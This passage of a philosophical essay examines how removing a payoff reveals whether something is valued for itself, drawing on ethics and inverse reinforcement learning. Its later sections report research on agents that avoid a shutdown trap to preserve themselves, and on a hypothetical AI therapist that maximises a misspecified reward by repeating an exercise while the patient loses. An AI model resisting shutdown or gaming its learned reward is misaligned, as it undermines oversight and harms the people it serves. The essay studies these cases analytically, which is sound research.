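An observer could also remove the enjoyment and leave the health benefit, perhaps by moving the runner to a dull treadmill.

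| Cost of a run | Both benefits (10) | Health benefit removed (3 left) | Enjoyment removed (7 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 4 | Runs | Stops | Runs |
| 8 | Runs | Stops | Stops |

If the drawbacks of running add up to 2, either benefit is enough to keep her running. Her persistence without the health benefit shows that enjoyment can sustain her running now, but not that it was her reason before, when she may have been thinking only of her heart. If the drawbacks add up to 8, she needs both benefits and will stop when either is removed. An observer who removed only one might conclude that she had been running purely for that benefit.

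Glaucon's ring changes what an honest person gives up as well as what he gains by being honest. Without the ring, an honest shepherd gives up the chance to steal a few sheep, but with it he gives up a kingdom. If he takes the kingdom, he evidently values justice less than a kingdom, but he may still value justice for itself. So even if everyone would misuse the ring, that would not show that justice belongs in the last class, the goods wanted only for what they bring.

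The man on the rack has the opposite problem, because his example demands more than Socrates needs. If he stays just until he dies, he must value justice enormously, but justice needs only some terminal value to belong in the middle class of goods. Glaucon sets such a high standard because Socrates also wants to show that it is always better to be just than unjust, which requires justice to outweigh any harm it brings. Glaucon also asks which of the two men is happier, and we can't tell that from their choices alone.

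### Measuring by price and by time

Whether someone continues a pursuit at a single level of burden shows only whether its terminal value to them is above or below that level. If the runner continues at a burden of 2 and stops at 4, an observer knows that running is worth between 2 and 4 to her without the health benefit. Testing more levels narrows the range.

Suppose the track charges an entry fee and the observer raises it until she stays at home. A run takes 2 in time and effort, so she will pay up to 8 while running improves her health and up to 1 once it no longer does. The drop of 7 is what the health benefit was worth to her, and the observer can calculate it without knowing how much time and effort a run takes. The terminal value is harder to find because it is the remaining fee of 1 plus the 2 in time and effort. An observer who couldn't measure the time and effort would know only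 that the terminal value was at least 1.

Whether a runner continues after the health benefit is removed does not show how much of the value of running came from enjoyment. Suppose running costs 2. A runner who gets 3 from enjoyment and 7 from health will continue without the health benefit, and so will a runner who gets all 10 from enjoyment. Fees distinguish them, because after the removal the second runner will pay up to 8 to keep running, while the first will pay only up to 1.

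Time and frequency are easier to record than the highest fee a person would pay, and they give an observer more information than just whether the person continues. But a fall in frequency doesn't directly measure how much of the pursuit's value came from the payoff, because each further run in a week, for example, may bring the runner less than the one before.

| Run of the week | Enjoyment | Health | Total |
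|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Second | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If each run has a downside worth 2 units of value, she runs three times a week with the health benefit and twice without it. Her running falls by only a third, although health supplied 12 of the 19 units of value she got from three runs. Similarly, the time people spend on puzzles after their pay stops can show that one group is keener than another, but someone who spends half as long as before did not necessarily get half the value from the money.

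These calculations also assume that removing the health benefit doesn't change the enjoyment. But a runner who learns that running doesn't improve her health may stop enjoying it.

### Mill's miser

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He therefore had to explain misers, who want money for itself, and people who love virtue without thinking of any reward. He answered that money and virtue can both begin as means to happiness and become parts of it. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, but people associate it with what it buys and come to want it for its own sake, even though it is still useful as a means.

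Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*, that Mill was contradicting himself. If people want money for itself, then pleasure isn't the only thing they want. This is a serious objection to Mill's theory, because he had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. But the objection relies on Mill's description of the miser being correct.

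Mill noticed that the desire to have money can keep growing while the desire for what it can buy fades. This is a natural case of devaluation, and the miser passes the test because he keeps collecting money.

Suppose the government withdraws the miser's banknotes and refuses to exchange them. The notes can no longer buy anything, and he would probably lose interest in collecting them. He had hardly wanted to buy anything, but an observer who saw only his loss of interest would conclude that he had wanted money for what it could buy. He may instead have wanted security, which money provides only while shops accept it. Or he may have loved money for itself, but only as long as it was still money.

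### Ends that depend on usefulness

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, explains how someone could love a thing for itself and still require it to be useful. She argues that philosophers' usual contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value conflates two distinctions. Final (or terminal) value is the value a thing has as an end, and its opposite is instrumental value. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself, and its opposite is extrinsic value, which comes from another source. A thing can therefore be valuable as an end because of its relation to other things.

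Korsgaard says people value some luxuries, such as mink coats and enamelled frying pans, partly for their own sakes, on condition that they are useful. Nobody would want coats if people didn't feel the cold, but someone who longs for a mink coat won't take a plastic parka instead, even if the parka is warmer.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept these examples but criticise Korsgaard's further claim that an end has extrinsic value if its value comes from our desire for it. They argue that what gives a thing its value may differ from the features we value it for. Perhaps a painting would be worthless if nobody cared about it, but a person who loves it for its colours loves something in the painting. The frying pan is a better example, because its usefulness depends on there being cooks and is also one of the things people prize about it.

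Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, goes further, suggesting that a thing's value for its own sake may sometimes depend on its instrumental value. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which declared slaves in the rebel states free. The signing is long over, but Kagan thinks we could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of the part it played. Without that history, it would probably have no such value. He makes a similar suggestion about a capable racing car.

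Removing a payoff can destroy the terminal value that the removal test was meant to reveal. If an admirer prizes a racing car for itself because it can win races, ruining the engine takes away both the prizes and her reason for loving the car. Lincoln's pen is different because no experimenter can undo what he did with it, and its admirers don't mind that nobody writes with it now.

### Can an end owe its value to something else?

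Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that Kagan's pen can't have value for its own sake at all:

1. If the pen has value for its own sake, it has it because of its instrumental value.
2. It has instrumental value because of the value of something else, namely what it helped to bring about.
3. So if the pen has value for its own sake, it has it because something else is valuable.

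But Tucker holds that a thing's value for its own sake can't derive from the value of something else. He thinks the pen has sentimental value instead, meaning that it can stir the feelings of people who care about Lincoln. In his view this makes it valuable to them neither as a means nor as an end.

One possible reply is that the second step fails for some useful things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of value that a thing might have in its own right because it is a means to an end, regardless of what that end is worth. For example, a locksmith may treasure an ingenious set of burglar's tools while thinking burglary is worthless or even bad.

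This reply works better for tools than for the pen. People treasure the pen because freeing slaves was good, and few would care about it if Lincoln had used it only to sign for a delivery. Tucker makes a similar point about a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which would have a different value if she had been a villain. Kagan's defenders need to say that the goodness of emancipation is a condition for treasuring the pen, but not what people treasure it for. Tucker can answer that such a condition still helps explain the pen's value, and I see no quick way for either side to settle that.

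The answer matters less to an observer using a removal test, because the test is about what a person values, while Tucker is asking what is good from an impartial point of view. He criticizes Korsgaard and Kagan for sliding from what people value to what is valuable. But he agrees that people can care about a thing that brings them nothing else worth having, and to care in that way is to place terminal value on the thing, in the sense used here, even if it isn't good as an end. So a person can place terminal value on something because it is useful, whether or not Tucker is right about goodness.

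One can also resist Korsgaard and Kagan by redescribing what has the value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, W. D. Ross would attribute the value to the fact that the frying pan plays a certain role in our lives, not to the pan itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this reverses the order of explanation. They say that if the existence of an untouched wilderness is good, it is good because the wilderness itself is valuable. On Ross's view, a runner who loves running only while it does her good would want a whole consisting of running and its benefit. On either description, she loses what she wanted when the benefit goes, so she stops.

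### Offering a swap

Compare three runners, each of whom gets 10 from a run and pays a cost of 2.

| What running is to her | Terminal value | Value of health benefit | Worth of a run after the benefit ends | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An end, whether or not it is healthy | 3 | 7 | 3 | Continues |
| An end only while it is healthy | 3, then 0 | 7 | 0 | Stops |
| Only a means to health | 0 | 10 | 0 | Stops |

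The second and third runners behave identically, and an entry fee doesn't distinguish them either, because each will pay up to 8 before the removal and nothing after it.

An observer can tell the second and third runners apart by leaving the health benefit in place and offering another way to get it. Suppose swimming would give each woman the same health benefit as running, at the same cost, but nothing else she values. Swimming and running are both worth 10 to the third runner, so she will switch if running costs even slightly more than swimming. To the second runner, swimming is worth 7 and running is worth 10, so she will pay up to 3 extra to run.

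The blog post *The Mark of the Instrumental* (2009) defends this kind of test for personal relationships. The philosopher Simon Keller had argued that relationships have only instrumental value, partly because unhappy ones that bring no benefits seem to have no value. The post replies that people may want a relationship only if it makes them happy, yet not want it for the sake of happiness. If a relationship were only a means, any other means to the same happiness would do just as well. But most people wouldn't exchange their spouse for a stranger, even if they knew that everyone would be equally happy afterwards. So a man who stops loving his wife and leaves when their marriage becomes miserable may still have loved her for herself.

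A swap is informative only if the substitute supplies every payoff of the original. Korsgaard's plastic parka doesn't, because a mink coat also impresses other people, and a buyer who refuses the parka may want that admiration. An imitation mink that was just as warm and looked real to everyone else would be a better test. Even then, a buyer might pay extra for real fur out of fear that somebody would discover the imitation.

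## What an observer may infer from persistence

A buyer who refuses imitation mink may love mink or may fear that someone will notice the fake, and an observer can rarely be certain which. But the observer can still consider how much more likely she is to refuse if she loves mink than if she doesn't. Persistence after a payoff is removed is likewise evidence that someone values the pursuit for its own sake, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how well the observer has ruled out other explanations.

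### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is

odds after = odds before × P(persistence if there is terminal value) / P(persistence if there is none).

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.3 is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio.

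The numbers here are illustrative. Before the blight, Alice's assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to the claim that she wants vegetables for their own sake, enough to give up ice cream. If the claim is true, there is a 0.9 chance that she will keep choosing them. The chance is below 1 because she may lose interest in vegetables that do her no good, like the runner who loves running only while it is healthy. If the claim is false, she may still keep choosing them for any of four reasons.

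| Reason for continuing without terminal value | Chance that it keeps her eating vegetables |
|---|---|
| Habit | 0.2 |
| Another payoff | 0.2 |
| Doubt that the payoff has gone | 0.15 |
| Hope that it will return | 0.1 |

If the four are independent, the chance that none of them operates is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.49, which leaves a 0.51 chance that she continues anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.51, or about 1.76, so odds of 3 to 7 become 5.3 to 7. Alice's persistence therefore raises the probability that she wants vegetables for themselves from 0.3 to 0.43, but she still probably doesn't.

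If the assistant cuts each of the four chances to 0.05, the chance that she continues without terminal value falls to 0.19, the likelihood ratio rises to about 4.9, and the probability that she wants vegetables for their own sake becomes 0.68.

If she had stopped in the original test, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.49, or about 0.2, and the probability would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.08. With these numbers, the assistant would learn more from her stopping than from her continuing, because people have more reasons to continue a pursuit that has no terminal value for them than to stop one that does. But her stopping would be evidence only against a liking strong enough to outweigh the ice cream.

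The result also depends on the assumption that the reasons are independent. If the other three reasons affected only people who were also acting from habit, the 0.51 would fall to 0.2 and the result would be 0.66. If no two reasons ever occurred together, the 0.51 would rise to 0.65 and the result would be 0.37.

The assistant also can't multiply the odds by 1.76 again each time Alice eats vegetables, which would raise the probability above 0.99 after ten dinners. If she ate them out of habit on Monday, she will probably do the same on Tuesday, so the second dinner adds little evidence. The assistant learns more by changing something between the two dinners.

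### What to measure next

The table lists seven measurements. Each has a different result if Alice wants vegetables for themselves than if some other explanation is correct.

| Measurement | If she wants vegetables for themselves | If another explanation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Check her beliefs | She may be sure that the health benefit has gone | Doubt: she thinks it may remain |
| Rule out a return | She continues | Hope: she stops |
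| Offer a substitute for the other payoffs | She refuses it, or pays extra for vegetables | Another payoff: she accepts it |
| Raise the cost | She continues until it exceeds what vegetables are worth to her | Doubt, hope or another payoff: she stops once it exceeds what that is worth |
| Change the setting | She continues | Habit: she wavers or stops |
| Follow her over time | Her choices stay fairly steady | Doubt: they change as evidence accumulates. Habit: they may change as unrewarded dinners accumulate |
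| See which results she attends to | She cares about taste and cooking | Doubt or hope: she follows news of the blight. Habit: she pays little attention to either |

Suppose Alice continues each time in the illustration. If she wants vegetables for themselves, the probability that she would continue is 0.9 throughout. If she does not, a successful check reduces that probability to 0.05.

| What the assistant has checked so far | Chance that she continues without terminal value | Probability that she wants vegetables for themselves |
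|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Habit, by changing the setting | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Also doubt, by checking her beliefs | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Also hope, by ruling out a return | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Also other payoffs, by offering a substitute | 0.19 | 0.68 |

A check raises the probability more once the assistant has dealt with the other explanations. Habit and other payoffs both start at 0.2, but checking habit first adds 0.05, while checking other payoffs last adds 0.12. An experimenter who can run only one check should not expect much from it, however well it works. An explanation that nobody has thought of is just as serious a problem, because it makes the final probability too high. If a fifth explanation had a 0.2 chance of keeping Alice at her vegetables, the final probability would be 0.53 instead of 0.68.

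The assistant could check Alice's beliefs by offering her a small bet that tonight's vegetables will prove healthier than ice cream. Her willingness to bet would be evidence of how strongly she believes this, even if she described her beliefs badly.

Making Alice give up more to choose vegetables is most useful when the assistant can estimate how much the other possible reasons are worth to her. Suppose that, as in the earlier examples, her doubt is worth 3 and keeping the option open is worth 0.5. Vegetables are also cheaper, and the saving is worth 1, so these reasons total 4.5. If she still chooses vegetables when she must give up something worth 6, some other reason is worth at least 1.5 to her. Habit has no obvious value of this kind, but a noticeable sacrifice may make her stop and think.

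Her behaviour over time is informative only if the assistant knows what happened in the meantime. If she persists out of doubt, more laboratory tests of the vegetables should change her mind even if she eats none. A habit that depends on a stored value should weaken only through unrewarded dinners, however many test results she reads. A slow decline doesn't rule out a terminal desire, because those can fade too.

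Attention to results is the easiest of the seven to observe. Alice is probably thinking about her health if she asks each week whether the soil has recovered, and probably not if she sends back overcooked broccoli but skips every article about the blight. The evidence is imperfect, since somebody who loves vegetables might follow the blight for fear of losing them altogether. It would help to offer her a choice between reading news about the health benefit and news about a tastier variety.

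### A useless key

Language models make some of these measurements easier, because an experimenter can repeat a situation many times with one detail changed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model picked up the key in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key.

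The fall from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model had mostly been collecting the key to open the door. The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. The model had little reason to expect a hidden door, because it could see the whole grid and its instructions explained keys and doors. But it could have misread the grid, or repeated a pattern from the many texts in which keys are worth having. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which fits either explanation and doesn't require the model to want keys.

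In another set of grids, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. That choice required no extra moves, so even a slight bias could produce it. The model reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in identical grids without a key.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) used matched versions of tasks in seven more realistic settings, where models used a computer's command line. It found that models behaved differently depending on whether an action was useful for the task, but warns that the matched versions do not cover every possible cause. It also treats a model's written reasoning as fallible evidence of why the model acted.

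### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that extract information from that activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A similar probe might show whether a model that fetches a useless key still represents a door, which would check its beliefs without relying on its own reports.

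*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether an agent keeps itself running as an end or only as a means. The experiments used simple agents in a 10 × 10 grid with a goal and a shutdown trap. Some agents were designed to preserve themselves as an end, and others sought a reward that they could collect only while running. Altman trained a neural network on records of the agents' behavior, then used a formula from quantum physics to measure how strongly two halves of the network depended on each other. The measure was higher for agents that preserved themselves as an end, and it separated the two kinds perfectly in 30 runs of each.

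Altman presents this as a way to find out what lies behind behaviour, but the network receives only external data, such as each agent's position, actions and rewards. Two agents with identical records would get identical scores, whatever they wanted. The perfect separation therefore shows that the two kinds of agent behaved differently in that grid. That is useful to know, but it doesn't solve the problem of telling a means from an end when both produce the same behaviour.

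The method also did badly outside its original conditions. It wrongly flagged between 40% and 75% of agents that imitated self-preserving ones. Even if it never missed a real case, a positive result with a 40% false-alarm rate would have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raise a probability of 0.3 only to 0.52. With a 75% false-alarm rate, the probability would rise only to 0.36. The difference between the two kinds of agent shrank from 0.863 in a 10 × 10 grid to 0.0025 in a 50 × 50 grid, and it slightly reversed in a new environment. Altman reports these failures and says they rule out practical use for now.

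Measuring an agent's internal states would be more direct than observing its behaviour, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that internal probes depend on how researchers interpret those states, just as behavioural measures depend on how they define goals and agents. Researchers can test an interpretation on simple agents with known rewards, but it may not hold for a language model, whose goals nobody specified so exactly.

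### When changed conditions reveal a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from actions, faces a mathematical version of the removal test's problem. Cao and colleagues prove that, in a single fixed environment, an observer can't identify the reward function from behaviour without also knowing how much the agent values being in each state. Any set of values is compatible with the behaviour, and each set corresponds to exactly one reward function.

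Watching an agent may not be enough to determine its reward function, as a count of the unknowns suggests. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers, one for each action in each state. The observer learns four action probabilities in each state, but only three are independent because they add up to 1. The observer therefore has 300 known quantities for 400 unknowns. The remaining 100 unknowns correspond to the values of the 100 states.

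Cao and colleagues assume that the agent chooses partly at random, taking better options more often. For Alice, a simple version of this assumption is

log(odds of choosing vegetables) = taste + γ × health.

Here "taste" is how much more she enjoys vegetables than ice cream, "health" is a single benefit that arrives later, and γ is the weight she gives to the future. Suppose γ is 0.8 and she chooses vegetables 88% of the time. The odds that she chooses vegetables are then about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. Any values of taste and health explain her choices if taste plus 0.8 times health equals 2.

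| Alice | Taste | Health | Chooses vegetables now | After the blight removes the health benefit | If γ falls to 0.5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves vegetables | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Doesn't mind which she eats | 0 | 2.5 | 88% | 50% | 78% |
| Dislikes vegetables | −2 | 5 | 88% | 12% | 62% |

An observer can't distinguish the three now, but could if either the environment or γ changed. In general, two environments or two values of γ, if different enough, also let an observer determine the reward up to an added constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding 10 to every reward changes no choice.

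Cao and colleagues define "different enough" exactly, but their condition is hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent condition that is easy to check. The observer writes a set of linear equations whose unknowns are the values of every state in both environments, so n states give 2n unknowns. The reward is recoverable, up to a constant, if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. In 100 randomly generated worlds with 18 states each, Rolland and colleagues found the required 35 independent equations every time.

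A pair of environments can pass this test and still be too similar to be useful. If γ fell only from 0.8 to 0.78, the Alice who dislikes vegetables would choose them 87% of the time instead of 88%. Her assistant would need thousands of dinners to be confident of the difference.

An observer can't infer some parts of an agent's reward, no matter how many environments they try. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any world containing something that changes independently of what the agent does, such as the weather. If Alice is happier on sunny days whatever she does, her choices won't reveal it, because she can't choose the weather.

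The observer may still be able to predict what Alice will do. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid while the wind pushed it about. After watching the agent under four different wind patterns, the observer could work out the best behaviour under any other, even though it never recovered the agent's full reward. Similarly, Alice's assistant can choose dinners well without knowing how much she likes sunshine.

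Narrowing the possible rewards in advance also helps. Rolland and colleagues modelled a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied for outside reasons. Behaviour in two environments was not enough to identify the firm's reward, but they recovered it exactly when they assumed that it depended only on sales, existing capital and new investment. As with Batson's list of motives for helping, the answer may be wrong if the assumptions exclude the real reward.

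### The agent has to know about the change

These results all assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. Like the argument from persistence, they also assume that Alice knows of the blight and that her conduct reflects what she wants now. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow their idealised model.

Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables, which have a taste value of −2 for her and a health benefit of 5, and she has not heard about the blight. She keeps choosing vegetables 88% of the time. An observer who assumes she knows about the blight will calculate a taste value of 2 and conclude that she loves them. If she instead thinks there is an even chance that the blight missed her farm, she will choose vegetables half the time, and the observer will conclude that she has no preference. In both cases, observing more dinners would make the observer more confident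 in the wrong conclusion.

If an observer stops assuming that the agent acts sensibly and tries to infer its beliefs and habits as well as its goals, behaviour alone isn't enough evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes the agent's reasoning, mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

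The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the indifferent planner, and it resembles a pure habit. They also describe two other extreme explanations that fit any behaviour equally well.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same thing whatever the reward | None | She eats vegetables automatically |
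| Takes whatever is most rewarding at once | 1 for each thing she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does for its own sake |
| Takes whatever is least rewarding at once | −1 for each thing she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

An observer who infers terminal value from every case of persistence is close to adopting the second explanation.

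Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here, because all three extreme explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Once a program can reproduce Alice's behaviour, it needs only a few more lines to describe any of the three. A realistic explanation needs many more, because it must state exactly how strong each of her biases is. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a realistic explanation gives another that is about as simple but says Alice wants the opposite.

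They prove that the extreme explanations are close to the simplest possible, at least in any reasonable programming language. They also argue that a realistic account is more complex, but leave this as a conjecture. It seems very plausible, since nobody has found a short formula for human irrationality.

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem, since a planner can have a fixed response for each of them. Without some assumption about the planner, an assistant can't be sure of serving Alice even moderately well, because whatever it does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

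Removal tests can still be useful, but their conclusions need assumptions that the behaviour cannot supply. The calculation about Alice assumed that her planner had a 0.2 chance of habit and a 0.15 chance of doubt. Without those assumptions, an observer could have inferred nothing about her wants from her dinners. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this sort. Those assumptions may be wrong in places, but researchers can argue about them separately, as they have over how often people act from habit.

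### Guaranteeing the result

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed, which an experimenter can test. More exactly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring about the outcome too. A woman who waters her plants intends them to grow, because she would have no reason to water them if they would grow anyway.

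The definition separates intended results from side effects. In another of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurers paid him anyway, but he would still want to burn it down if something else were certain to destroy the car. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

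Persistence does not by itself separate means from ends. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and work the machine, because it would skip either step if someone else were certain to do it. To learn whether a result is the end, the experimenter has to guarantee the results that come after it. If the robot still goes for beans when the coffee is certain to arrive without them, it is not getting them just to make that coffee. This way of removing a payoff, the free supply method, leaves other payoffs in place.

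Several payoffs can be reasons for the same act, so Ward and colleagues extend the definition to sets of outcomes. They describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her tax, but who wouldn't donate for only one of these benefits. Suppose each is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 4. If she is guaranteed any one of them whether or not she donates, the other two are still worth 6, so she donates. An observer who tested one payoff at a time would see her persist each time and might conclude that she loves giving for its own sake. If the observer guaranteed any two, she would gain only 3 by donating and would stop.

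Intention in this sense depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is certain. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to changes in its situation and never changes course without something to gain. They apply the behavioural version to the game-playing agent that ran past a coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin directly in front of the agent did not change its behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its run.

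Their experiments with the language model GPT-4 show how a guarantee can change more than the experimenter intended. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help instead. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, the model advised him to take the aspirin. The behavioural definition implies that the model had intended him to get help, which seems right.

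In another test, the model translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. The guarantee may have changed the model's beliefs, if the model hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the mention of the explosive may have changed the model's goals, leading it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful.

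An experimenter can check for this by mentioning the outcome without guaranteeing it. In the second test, the user could name the explosive and say that he doesn't know how to make it. If the model refuses even then, naming the explosive was enough to cause the refusal. A removal test on Alice could include a similar comparison, in which she reads an article about blight that says her vegetables are unaffected. If the article alone changes what she eats, the news of the real blight changed more than the health benefit she expected.

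### What a wrong inference can cost

How sure an observer needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that after the blight, a vegetable dinner is worth 3 to Alice if she wants vegetables for themselves and nothing if she doesn't, while ice cream is worth 2 either way. Compared with ice cream, vegetables leave her 1 better off in the first case and 2 worse off in the second, so they are the better choice only if the probability of terminal value is above two-thirds. The assistant should switch to ice cream if that probability is 0.43, and keep cooking vegetables, by a narrow margin, if it is 0.68. Either mistake would be small, and Alice could complain if the assistant chose wrongly.

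The mistake is much more serious in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, where an agent passes through a penalised step to reach a prize and then waits a long time to try again. Suppose the step earns −1, the prize earns 100, and waiting earns 0 and lasts 100 turns on average. Each round takes about 102 turns and earns 99, so an agent that keeps going for the prize averages about 0.97 a turn. An agent that stays on the step averages −1.

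Suppose a program has learned from a person's choices to give the step a reward of 5. Under its learned rewards, a full round earns 105 in 102 turns, or about 1.03 a turn. Staying on the step earns 5 every turn, so the program never leaves.

The error can be much smaller than that. Staying on the step looks better whenever its learned reward is above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the prize. This threshold falls as the prize gets rarer. If the average wait were 1,000 turns instead of 100, a learned reward of 0.1 would be enough.

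Marklund and colleagues suggest how this could happen outside a toy world. Therapists often treat people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist that learned from transcripts of such sessions might come to treat each short success as valuable in itself. A cured patient needs no more sessions, so the program could collect more of its learned reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A person watching would probably notice and correct this mistake, but the program might then start to value some other step of the treatment for its own sake.

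The program's own score would not show the problem. In the three-state world, it would record an average of 5 a turn, almost five times its estimate for going for the prize, while the person it had learned from lost 1 every turn.
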